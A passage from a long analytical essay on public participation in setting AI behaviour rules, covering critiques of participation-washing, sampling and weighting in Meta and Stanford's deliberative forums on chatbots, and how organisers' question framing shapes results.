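Critics of participatory AI object to that freedom. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned of "participation-washing," in which an organization uses the language of participation to cover a process that gives people no real influence. They had seen it in international development and urban planning. For example, when cities required workshops before approving building projects, some of the workshops were only for show, and the experts ignored what residents said.

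Much of this criticism goes back to Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder. At the bottom, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, people can speak but officials may disregard them. Citizens share or hold the power to decide only on the top rungs. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys and one-off consultations in the middle, and Meta's forums and OpenAI's ranking study would belong there too.

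*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes Arnstein's warning that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim they considered all sides while only some benefit. It adds a colonial precedent from the 1920s, when British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and customs, which made foreign rule look like self-government. The comparison is harsh, but it came from inside the industry. Birhane did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and all the co-authors were at DeepMind or Google.

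Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that it is wrong for the public to depend on a developer's will, even when the developer behaves well and follows the public's advice. A benevolent dictator may treat people well, but they have no guarantee that the good treatment will continue. Similarly, a developer that adopts the public's preferred rule on romantic chatbots this year can drop it next year, and it can decide whom to invite and which suggestions count.

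The objection has become more pointed recently. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that approaches described as democratic may be democratic in name only, depending on how public input is turned into rules. In the Brussels address, Chwalisz asked whether exercises that AI labs commission about themselves could ever be real oversight or were "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking," although she also called them important building blocks.

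Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why participation often changes so little. They analyzed 22 documents on three American cases: a tool for screening families in Allegheny County, Detroit's police surveillance program, and an Oakland ordinance that gave residents a say in the police's purchases of surveillance technology. They argue that public agencies recognize participation in forms they can file, such as attendance counts and coded comments. Suggestions for improving a system fit these forms more easily than demands not to deploy it, which tend to disappear from the record. Detroit fully documented its participation but changed nothing. Oakland did better, but its ordinance had an exception for "exigent circumstances" that the campaigners behind it immediately recognized as a loophole.

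Three cases chosen for their differences cannot show how common the problem is, but they do weaken the argument for localism. Residents of Detroit were as close to the decision as anyone could be, and that did not give them power over it.

These critics would accept participation under certain conditions. Sloane and colleagues want organizers to treat participation as work, with pay, consent and a way to opt out. They would accept a short consultation if its organizers designed it for a particular setting and took care to hear from the right people. They would expect anything that claims to serve justice to be a genuine, long-term partnership, and they doubt that a company selling AI products could manage that.

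Birhane and colleagues look for whether participants benefit, have real influence over the project, and are free to refuse. One of their good examples is transnational. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organized themselves to build translation tools for African languages, voted on their own meeting agendas, and could object to or veto one another's proposals. In another, a Māori community in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of its language, then kept the data from companies so that any resulting technology would benefit Māori first. Birhane and colleagues insist that no exercise run by a private company can substitute for democratic politics.

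Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to require participation. An independent person trained in involving the public would advise on whom to include and check that the developer considered their input. The developer would have to disclose what it heard and what it did in response, and participants could contest that account. The EU's AI Act falls well short of this because it asks providers to involve outside stakeholders only "when relevant."

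Companies can reply that they never claimed to be handing over power. OpenAI called its grant program a complement to government regulation and said AI needs strong public oversight, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*. Defenders can also say that influence comes in degrees. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) treats company forums as first steps and proposes a way to measure how far an organization has handed over its decisions. Today, without an advisory forum, employees would usually write the rules alone.

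A published result can also be used against the company that paid for it. If Meta released AI glasses that decide on their own when to record, journalists could point out that most Americans in its own forum opposed the idea. That gives participants some leverage, even without formal power. But it depends on the company publishing results it dislikes, which is also the company's choice.

The power objection is much weaker when a company only wants to learn what people prefer and describes its poll as a poll.

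### Whether more participation is needed

Most of the power critics want participants to have more control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that widening participation is usually a mistake to begin with. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The core of the argument has four premises:

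1. Participation is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification.
2. One such justification is that power is coercive, affects people's lives pervasively, or draws them into a shared system of cooperation.
3. AI does not create any of these conditions. A sentencing algorithm is coercive because courts are, and its effects come from the institution that uses it.
4. Existing democratic institutions already govern much of what the new forms of participation would cover.

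If these claims are true, the sensible course is to improve existing institutions. Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A country worried about teenagers and romantic chatbots might then do better to strengthen its consumer-protection agency and make it accountable to the public than to join a worldwide dialogue. Himmelreich adds that participation favors people with time, money and connections, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that usually prompt calls for it. A majority could, for example, vote for a rule that harms a minority.

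Critics have attacked the third premise in two ways. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that AI coerces people in a broad sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it and nobody can opt out of all three. This stretches the meaning of "coerces", and it hardly fits companion apps, which people can choose not to use. Wielinga and Buijsman give a better counterexample in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. Social networks and search engines pervasively affect people's lives, and they could not exist in their present form without their algorithms. Much the same is true of a chatbot, since no older institution behind it could be held responsible instead.

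The cost premise depends heavily on the method, since it applies much more to a global assembly than to a collective dialogue.

A transnational case challenges the fourth premise most. The United States has democratic institutions with authority over OpenAI. Peru's congress can regulate what OpenAI sells in Peru but has no authority over the Model Spec, and Peruvians cannot vote for the American officials who have power over the company. People in countries without free elections have no democratic institution to turn to. Himmelreich's defenders could answer that the remedy is cooperation between regulators or a treaty, and that a survey of a thousand people gives Peru no authority either. That is fair, but such cooperation barely exists yet, and developers are setting defaults now.

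Even within one democracy, the premise is incomplete. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that a law usually leaves many important choices open. A law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark would not mean that the public had decided translators could lose their jobs to AI. Likewise, a law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines does not settle whether they may flirt. At present, developers make the choices that the law leaves open.

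Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project takes a middle position. In an interview with TriplePundit, Siddarth warned against putting everything under direct democratic control or involving government in everything, and called for "a better intermediary layer" between them. The dispute continues among philosophers. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight skeptical arguments as misconceptions but accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks. Pandey, a co-author, later documented how little participation had achieved in Detroit, so a person can evidently consider most participation so far hollow and still want more of it.

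### What would weaken each objection

The case for localism would be much weaker if people in different countries wanted nearly the same rules, because local knowledge would then add little. It would also weaken if a worldwide exercise produced wording precise enough to train a model on and a developer used it. Large differences between countries that persist after discussion would strengthen the case.

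Evidence that companies adopted public recommendations would be weak evidence against the power objection, since the companies may have wanted those changes anyway. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the public asked for something costly to the company, such as a companion app that discourages heavy use, and the company complied because it had bound itself in advance. The evidence would be stronger still if participants had been able to reject the product outright and an independent body had checked what the company did with their answers.

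The strength of Himmelreich's argument depends on what happens when governments act. Existing institutions may be enough if one country's law leads developers to change a default everywhere, or if small countries regularly get the rules they ask for. The argument looks weaker if laws keep leaving most AI behavior norms to developers, and weaker still if regulators begin to rely on transnational exercises when writing their own rules, because the exercises would then provide something regulators lacked.

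## How countries and participants are chosen and weighted

A developer or regulator needs to know whose views the results of a transnational exercise represent before relying on them. That depends on which countries the organizers included, whom they recruited there and how much each answer counted. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots is a good example because Stanford published detailed figures on all three.

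### Choosing the countries

Meta picked Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Chang and colleagues describe as countries with many Meta users. That is a sensible way for a company to consult its customers, but these countries have only about 8 percent of the world's people, and none is in Africa or Asia. The 2024 forum added five countries, including India and Nigeria, which brought the total to nine, with a little under a third of the world's population.

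Even a well-drawn sample from one country doesn't show what people in other countries think, including neighboring ones. Picking four countries at random would do little to help, because four are too few to represent nearly 200. It makes more sense to choose countries that differ in ways likely to matter, such as income or religion, and to report each country's results separately.

UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, an ordinary opinion poll, came closer to this. UNDP, the UN's development agency, chose 21 countries at different stages of development, from Comoros to Japan, and ran the survey in 36 languages. It describes the survey as representing 63 percent of the world's population. That is the share of people who live in the 21 countries, and more than half of them are in India or China.

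CIP sets targets for world regions in its Global Dialogues, so the mix of countries within a region probably depends on who belongs to the panel run by Prolific, its recruiting firm. Some countries are also missing from these exercises for political reasons.

Hadfield proposes a score for how closely a sample matches a population:

score = 1 − ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here p is a group's share of the sample and q is its share of the population. If a sample is half Indian and half American, and the population is 80 percent Indian and 20 percent American, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.7. The score is 0.3 below 1 because 30 percent of the participants would have to be Indian instead of American for the sample to match the population.

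Over seven rounds, the Global Dialogues had average scores of 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continents and 0.60 for countries. The country score means that about 40 percent of participants would have had to come from other countries to match the world's population. In a reply to a reader, CIP called one round a "stratified representative sample." That description is fair for gender and roughly fair for continents, but not for countries.

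### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

The table follows YouGov's recruitment for the 2023 forum in each country, from the first survey to the weekend itself.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
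| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Took part, as a share of those invited | 32% | 40% | 44% | 41% | 39% |

A participant had to join a panel, answer the first survey, express interest and then give up much of a weekend. Brazilians were the most likely to express interest but the least likely to turn up. Across the four countries, about one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part, though some of the others weren't invited because they were in the control group.

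People commonly drop out of deliberations before the end. In *Deliberating AI in India*, Serban reports on a national deliberative poll that began with 1,068 people. It placed 570 of them in its participant and control groups, and 271 completed the final survey. Dropout can skew the sample because people who stay are likely to have more free time, better internet connections and more interest in AI than those who drop out.

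### Raking the sample

YouGov then applied *weighting*, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matched a population's known make-up. It mainly used *raking*, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on all of them.

Suppose 100 people attend a forum. Sixty are under 45 and 60 have a degree, but in the population half of adults are under 45 and 40 percent have a degree. The organizers first weight the younger people's answers by 50/60 and the older people's by 50/40, which corrects the ages. Degree holders still make up about 58 percent of the weighted sample, so the organizers scale them down to 40 percent and everyone else up to 60 percent. That changes the age balance slightly, so they repeat both steps.

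| Group | People in the room | After matching age | After matching education | After further rounds | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, degree | 40 | 33.3 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 0.60 |
| Under 45, no degree | 20 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 25.9 | 1.29 |
| 45 or over, degree | 20 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| 45 or over, no degree | 20 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 1.71 |

After weighting, an older person without a degree counts nearly three times as much as a younger graduate. The sample now matches the population on age and education, but the results lose some precision because they depend more heavily on fewer people. In this example, the 100 participants give about as much information as 84 people from a perfectly proportioned sample.

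YouGov raked the forum's samples by the combination of age and gender, and by education. For the United States, it also raked by race and took its targets from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey. It weighted the participants and the control group separately.

### Do the results generalize to each country?

Chang and colleagues' weighting does not make their results "generalizable to the general population of the four countries," as they claim it does. Raking corrects for age, gender and education, but can't correct for curiosity about AI or willingness to discuss it with strangers. If older Brazilians who enjoy video calls are unusually relaxed about chatbots, giving their answers more weight would bring the sample's age distribution closer to the population's while making its opinions less typical.

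Stanford's report supports the claim by comparing participants with the control group, whose initial opinions were similar except in Germany. But everyone in both groups had told YouGov that they would like to take part, so the comparison can't show whether volunteers resemble the 10,868 people who did not express interest. Comparing the participants' first answers with those people's answers would be a better test, and it would cost little because YouGov had already surveyed them.

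The education figures are another check, but the report gives two sets for participants. The share of Brazilian participants with primary education or less is 7.7 percent in one set and 21.7 percent in the other. The first set is probably a head count, because its percentages correspond to whole numbers of people, in this case 26 out of 336. The second is probably the sample after weighting. If so, those 26 people counted almost three times each, on average, and made up more than a fifth of the Brazilian result.

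YouGov's raking should have given both Brazilian groups the same national education profile, but even after weighting, only 13.2 percent of the control group had primary education or less. Either one of the groups missed its target or YouGov raked on broader education categories than Stanford used in its report. The American groups matched much more closely, with 62 percent of each having at least some higher education.

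The report gives the share of Spanish participants with higher education as 5,880 percent, an obvious misprint. Subtracting the other categories from 100 percent implies about 49 percent. In Germany, Stanford had no data on education after secondary school. Before weighting, about 65 percent of German participants held the Abitur, the certificate that gives access to university. That is far above the share among all German adults, and without better data readers cannot tell how well the weights corrected the difference.

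Experience with AI is probably a bigger problem. About 60 percent of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, which took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release. That share is almost certainly higher than among all adults in these countries. American users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favorable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance.

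Suppose that only 30 percent of American adults had used a chatbot at the time, and that users were 25 points more favorable than non-users. The sample, with 60 percent users, would then overstate support by 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 points. An error that large would not change the main finding on romance in the United States, where 73 percent of participants wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship only. But it could easily reverse a close result, such as the 50.7 percent support among American participants for letting chatbots give potentially offensive answers if users knew about it beforehand.

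The forum's results are best read as the views of willing panel members, adjusted for a few basic characteristics. They are still much more informative about a country than a survey of a company's most enthusiastic users would be.

### How many people per country

Even a perfectly random sample has *sampling error*, the uncertainty that comes from asking only some of the population. For a result near 50 percent, the usual margin is

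margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of people. About 1,000 people spread over 70 countries is some 14 per country, which gives a margin of 26 percentage points. If 7 of 14 Kenyans favored a rule, the true figure for Kenya could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent.

The table also shows how far apart two countries' results have to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

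| Exercise | People per country | Margin for one country, in points | Difference needed between two countries, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round of Global Dialogues | 14 | ±26 | 37 |
| Meta's 2024 forum | 177 | ±7 | 10 |
| Meta's 2023 forum | 386 | ±5 | 7 |
| UNDP's 2025 survey | 1,000 | ±3 | 4 |

A global dialogue can get more precise estimates by combining neighboring countries. In a round of 1,000 people, CIP's target for Southeast Asia would give about 85 participants and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large regional difference, unless nearly all of the region's participants come from one country.

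These margins assume that every answer counts equally, and unequal weights widen them. According to Hadfield, weighting multiplies the number of people needed for a given precision by the *design effect*:

design effect = q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ + … + qₖ²/pₖ

If rural people are 40 percent of a population but only 5 percent of a sample, the design effect is 0.4²/0.05 + 0.6²/0.95, or about 3.6, so 1,000 participants are only as informative as about 280. Most of the loss comes from relying on 50 rural people to represent 40 percent of the population. Having too many city dwellers wastes money but does much less harm.

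The Global Dialogues reach few people in the countryside. After weighting by country and by urban or rural residence, an average round is only as informative as an unweighted sample of 96 people. Weighting also cannot add a missing group, because it only multiplies the answers people gave. For example, it cannot represent rural Ethiopians if none take part.

Recruiting many more people doesn't solve this by itself. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, averages about 57,600 people per round, and Hadfield calculates that its weighted results are as informative as a sample of about 5,700. But it covers fewer countries than the Global Dialogues and matches the world's population less closely. Large national samples are better for comparing countries, while a worldwide sample with few people per country is better for finding opinions that organizers would otherwise miss.

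### How much each country counts

A company that wants a single worldwide figure also has to decide how much weight to give each country, which can change the result. In 2023 Stanford asked whether users should be able to interact with chatbots in any legal way they like, whether or not they have been informed. Support after discussion was 63.7 percent in Brazil, 47.3 percent in Germany, 47.5 percent in Spain and 41.8 percent in the United States.

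The table combines these results in three ways, using current populations of about 213 million, 84 million, 49 million and 342 million.

| Method | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Combined support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each country | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50.1% |
| By population | 31% | 12% | 7% | 50% | 49.7% |
| By square root of population | 30% | 19% | 14% | 38% | 50.1% |

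A press release could announce a majority under the first method but not the second. But the combined figures have a margin of error of two to three points, so the forum can't show which side of 50 percent the public is on. The three methods agree closely only because Brazil and the United States are both large and lie on opposite sides of the average.

Meta's choice of the four countries affects any combined result here more than the choice among these weights does. With equal weights, support would fall to 45.5 percent without Brazil and rise to 52.8 percent without the United States.

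Weights matter much more when countries differ greatly in size. Meta recruited 300 Americans and 250 Indians for its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*. If their responses were weighted by national population, India would make up about 81 percent of the combined result, and each Indian participant would count about five times as much as each American. If 70 percent of Indians and 40 percent of Americans supported a feature, combined support would be 55 percent with the two countries weighted equally and 64 percent with them weighted by population.

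For rules on how a chatbot treats individual users, weighting countries by population is the most natural choice because it counts each person equally. Hadfield takes it as the default but accepts that other purposes may call for other weights. Critics can object that a few very large countries could then decide a rule for everyone else. Weighting countries equally, as the UN General Assembly does, would make one Fijian count more than 1,500 times as much as one Indian. The square-root method is a compromise, giving small countries more influence than population weighting does but less than large countries have.

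A company might prefer to weight countries by their number of users, since the rule affects users most directly. That would favor countries where its product is already popular and leave out people who avoid the product because they dislike its behavior.

Stanford avoids having to weight countries by reporting national results separately. A developer that sets one worldwide rule will eventually have to combine national results. It should announce its weights before it sees the answers, then report whether another reasonable set of weights would have reversed the result.

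### People whom online panels miss

Roughly two billion people do not use the internet, and no weighting formula can recover their views from an online sample. Some of them will still deal with AI systems soon, perhaps through a clinic or a government office. Many will eventually go online, after the defaults for how AI behaves have already been set.

Telephone surveys reach some of these people. For UNDP's 21-country survey, the polling firm GeoPoll called people in 19 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and used web panels of randomly selected members in Germany and the United States. According to UNDP, in some cases GeoPoll dialed random numbers and set quotas for age, gender and education. The calls still could not reach people without phones. For some surveys, Gallup sends interviewers to homes in sampled areas, where software randomly picks which household member to interview.

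People selected at random can still decline to take part. In March 2025, 89 percent of the people Pew Research Center contacted from its randomly recruited American panel completed a survey, but the response rate was 3 percent when it included everyone who had refused to join the panel or later left it. Random recruitment still has an advantage over an opt-in panel, because people can't sign themselves up and the researchers know whom they tried to reach.

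A weekend of video discussion is harder for everyone to join than a phone call. Organizers would have to lend devices and find places with a connection, as the 2021 Global Assembly on climate did for some of its members. A cheaper safeguard would be to ask two or three of the forum's questions in a phone survey and check whether the forum's participants started out with typical views.

Language also excluded people from the 2024 forum, which used only four languages for its five countries. Nigerians who spoke only Hausa and Indians who spoke only Tamil could not take part. Stanford CDDRL nonetheless calls the participants representative samples of the general population. Its narrower claim that the sample was representative by gender is easier to accept.

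Unrepresentative samples can still show how countries differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about everyday behavior. On average, 70 percent of a society's participants were students, and the average age was 28. The survey also asked about broader values that nationally representative surveys had measured. The two sets of national averages correlated at 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God, where 1 would be a perfect match.

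These numbers are encouraging for comparing how strict countries are, but less useful for finding out whether most people support a rule. If true support in three countries is 30, 40 and 50 percent, and student samples give 50, 60 and 70 percent, the correlation is perfect even though every student figure is 20 points too high. Eriksson and colleagues also found that the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full samples, but this is a weak test because most of the full samples were students.

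### Simulated participants

A developer with only 14 Kenyans in a sample might ask an AI model to simulate a thousand more. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models can accurately estimate national differences by asking four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how people in each society would rate 150 situations. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Their estimates of which societies were stricter correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33, well below the student samples' results on broader values. Prompting in local languages helped only modestly.

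Simulating discussion did not work either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared simulated citizens with a real 2017 deliberative poll of South Koreans on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six AI models, they created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

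Among real participants who took a side, 57 percent initially wanted to resume construction. The simulated figures ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. Support hardly moved during the real discussions, from 59.3 to 59.2 percent, but it shifted by up to 18 points in the simulated ones, and all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. The simulated debates made little difference to the final results, which were within nine points of those produced when each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier statements.

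Jang and colleagues also found that simulated people's answers varied too little. In a separate comparison with Korean surveys, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 4 to 8 percent of the time, while two simulated people with the same characteristics did so nearly half the time. Simulating a thousand Kenyans would therefore make the margin of error look smaller than it is, because it would not add a thousand independent opinions.

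The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the real event lasted three days and included expert presentations, so an improved simulation might give better results. The simulated citizens did produce varied arguments on both sides, so a developer could use them to check a briefing for missing arguments before real participants read it.

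## Who chooses the questions

Participants in even a perfect sample can answer only the questions that organizers ask. At the end of the 2023 forum on chatbots, 64 percent of Brazilian participants agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way they like, whether or not they are informed. Only 38 percent agreed that informed users should be free to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships." A chatbot romance breaks no law, so anyone who accepts the broader freedom should also accept the narrower one, but at least a quarter of the Brazilian participants accepted only the broader one.

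Chang and colleagues published both figures. A company that asked only one of these questions could have truthfully reported that most Brazilians want users left alone or that just over a third accept chatbot romance, depending on which it chose.

### Shaping a result without a false statement

Organizers choose the topic, the options, the briefing and the experts, and each choice can change the result, even though everything the participants hear may be true. Suppose a company holds a forum on romantic chatbots. If the topic is how such a chatbot should behave, participants aren't asked whether the company should sell one. If the options are romance with a warning and romance without one, most people will probably choose the warning, including some who would have preferred a ban. A briefing that describes a widower comforted by a chatbot on page 1 and a teenager distressed by one on page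 12 will leave a different impression from a briefing that reverses the order. Three engineers will answer a question about loneliness differently from three psychologists.

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) describe much of this happening at a European Commission panel on virtual worlds, which brought together 150 EU citizens over three weekends in early 2023. They attended every session. The panel was asked what should "guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds," but not whether Europe should develop them at all. The briefing's first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually while shopping online, and medicine and education came later. Commission staff were the most prominent group among the experts, ahead of academics and company representatives. One speaker was a director at the carmaker Renault. The organizers also played a three-minute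 promotional film about Renault's use of virtual worlds, without warning that it was biased or presenting an opposing view.

Timing also mattered, because the experts answered participants' questions only at the end of the first weekend, after the groups had begun work on their recommendations. An improvisational theater troupe gave comic answers to the same questions. On the last weekend, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. More than a quarter of the panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labor market, while only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation.

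Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel built support for existing EU policy, which they think favors large technology companies. Their account shows how the organizers narrowed the discussion, but it can't show how much this changed the recommendations, because no comparable panel worked from a different question and briefing. The participants might have favored investment anyway. Petit and Oleart also accept that any deliberation has to narrow its topic somewhat.

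They saw a similar pattern at a Belgian panel on AI in 2024. Its 60 participants could discuss AI's risks as well as its opportunities, but the organizers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China. Someone who accepts that Europe is behind has a reason to want more investment before hearing anything about how AI affects people. Missions Publiques, a contractor that helped run both panels, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology, so contractors can influence the agenda too.

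### What the 2023 forum asked

The table sorts the 2023 forum's 38 proposals by subject. It counts each of the four options for how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot as a separate proposal. It leaves out two questions that asked people to place themselves on a scale.

| Subject | Proposals | Proposals that depend on someone knowing or agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to a bot | 4 | 4 |
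| Sources of information | 3 | 0 |
| Whose perspectives to draw on | 7 | 0 |
| Using past conversations | 3 | 3 |
| Using the user's online activity | 3 | 1 |
| Predictable or edgy answers | 3 | 0 |
| Potentially offensive answers | 4 | 1 |
| Questions outside the chatbot's intended use | 2 | 0 |
| Seeming human | 2 | 2 |
| Emotional cues and conversational tactics | 2 | 2 |
| Romance with a chatbot | 3 | 2 |
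| Help with human relationships | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 17 |

No proposal covered whether a company should release a chatbot, how the chatbot should earn money, who should pay when it causes harm, or how it should treat children. Participants named job losses as a risk of AI, but none of the proposals they rated was about work.

Some proposals also stated a benign purpose. In one, chatbots would use past conversations "to offer the best user experience." In another, they would use conversational tactics to draw out a user's "deepest thoughts and feelings" in order to offer support, and only if the user was informed. Between 56 and 71 percent of participants in each country favored these tactics. Participants might well have felt differently about a company using the same tactics to sell advertising or keep a lonely person talking for longer. Opposition is also hard to interpret because the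 tactics were proposed only on the condition that the user was informed. Opponents could have wanted chatbots never to use these tactics, or they could have seen no need for the condition.

Democracy Technologies reports that Meta devised its forums to collect public input on pressing questions about its own products. The forum lasted only a weekend, so it could not cover everything. It is reasonable for a company to ask only about things it is prepared to change, but the answers then provide little evidence of whether people want the product.

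The 2024 forum's guiding question was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users," according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes from the results that the public in the five countries broadly supports a vision for personalized AI. This conclusion has some basis, since participants could reject particular proposals, but the guiding question already assumed that agents would be proactive and personalized.

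### Human rights in the wording

Seven of the 2023 proposals concerned whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on. German support for drawing on the user's national organizations was 30.0 percent when the proposal applied "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups," and 70.4 percent when it applied "unless the perspectives are inconsistent with fundamental human rights or marginalize some groups."

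Neither version is neutral, so the 40-point gap does not measure the effect of adding a phrase about human rights to a neutral question. A third proposal, that chatbots should take their information primarily from the user's national organizations, came closest to neutral wording. The table compares support for all three after discussion.

| Use of national organizations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
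|---|---|---|---|---|
| For perspectives, regardless of human rights | 44% | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| As the main source of information, with no condition | 69% | 51% | 61% | 59% |
| For perspectives, unless inconsistent with human rights | 61% | 70% | 68% | 62% |

The comparison is rough because information and perspectives differ. Still, "regardless" scored 20 to 27 points below the plain proposal in every country. "Unless" scored 19 points above the plain proposal in Germany, but only 7 above it in Spain and 3 in the United States, and 8 points below it in Brazil. Outside Germany, most of the gap seems to come from people's dislike of ignoring human rights, with the promise to respect them adding little.

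Chang and colleagues take the results as a sign of shared values. They write that participants cared most about whether the organizations respected human rights and marginalized groups. There is a good case for this reading, because the two versions describe different policies. A German who wants a chatbot to cite national bodies, but not ones that persecute a minority, would answer as most Germans did. The phrase also did not always change people's answers. Before discussion, Brazilians supported both versions almost equally, at 53.5 and 53.4 percent, and a gap of 18 points appeared only afterward. But on the matching pair of proposals about local organizations, Brazilians already had a gap of more than 12 points at the start, so this evidence is mixed.

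The phrase may also have attracted support because few people like to tell a researcher that they would disregard human rights. It leaves open which rights are meant and who would judge a violation. One supporter may be thinking of torture and another of abortion or blasphemy, and a developer would have to choose between these interpretations. So although the results are decent evidence that people in these four countries care about human rights in general, they only weakly suggest agreement on what a chatbot should say.

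Organizers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning participants to see the proposal with no condition, with the human-rights condition, or with another condition such as "unless inconsistent with the country's traditions." If the traditions condition raised support as much as the human-rights condition, participants would probably be responding to the reassurance of having any condition at all. Asking about a concrete case would be even more useful, such as whether a chatbot should repeat a health ministry's claim that homosexuality is a disease.

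### The charge of Western framing

Some critics object to the whole outlook behind such proposals, in which individual users have interests, companies inform them and get their consent, and human rights set the outer limits. These critics say organizers present a Western view of the problem as if it were neutral.

The 2023 proposals on past conversations illustrate the objection. A woman who tells a chatbot about a family quarrel also reveals things about her husband and mother, but the proposals cover only what she knows and her right to delete the record. The proposals on romance cover what users may do, but not how the practice might affect marriages or a religious community. Only the proposals on help with human relationships address what other people know, and the remedy there is again to inform an individual.

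Ubuntu, which Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem summarized as "I am because we are," offers a different starting point. If relationships make people who they are, a forum on romantic chatbots might first ask how these products affect families and neighbors, and only later what the user has agreed to. The Māori community that kept its language recordings from companies also treated consent as the community's to give or refuse. Indigenous participants in UNESCO's workshops asked for a role in the first draft, which would let such communities choose the starting point themselves.

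*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), by a Google team with members in the United States and India, makes a related criticism of the technology, which it describes as the product of "specific engineering choices rooted in Western concepts of rationality." The team surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked them to choose, from a list of 19, the three social identities that mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition was the most common choice, at 48 percent, followed by family at 39 percent. Only 11 percent chose occupation. Ethnicity or tribe was chosen by 34 percent overall and 70 percent in Nigeria, although the Nigerian respondents were all under 35 and answered in English. When describing culture in their own words, people in sub-Saharan Africa tended to call it a "total way of life."

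These results show that many people understand culture as something they share with others, but not who people think should make decisions about it. When respondents were asked what AI should do if it is unsure how to depict a culture, they could choose adding a disclaimer, offering several versions for the user to pick from, declining, or "other." Only "other" left room to answer that the community concerned should decide.

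The main reply is that people outside the West also choose consent. In 2023, 83 percent of Brazilians supported letting chatbots use a person's online activity with permission, the highest share of the four countries. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants in the 2024 forum, who came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if this was not transparent to them. According to Meta, both Indians and Americans in 2025 wanted culturally tailored agents but preferred agents to ask about their culture rather than guess it from their location or language. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes this openness to chatbots, as long as people are properly informed, as a recurring theme of the forums.

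This is strong evidence that consent appeals to people well beyond Europe and North America, and it would be patronizing to assume that Nigerians don't care about being asked. It does not show that they prefer consent to remedies that were not on the list, such as a ban or a community decision. Consent also mattered less to Brazilians than to Americans on at least one question. In Brazil, 65 percent supported the proposal on online activity even when it left out permission, and adding permission raised support by 18 points, compared with 27 in the United States.

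### Sharing control of the agenda

Advisory committees are the usual safeguard. According to Stanford CDDRL, academics from two Indian institutions, Ashoka University and the Institute of Technology-Jodhpur, vetted the briefing for the 2025 forum on AI agents, along with the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology. CDDRL's announcement lists the institutions but not the individuals, and Stanford's report on the 2023 forum lists neither.

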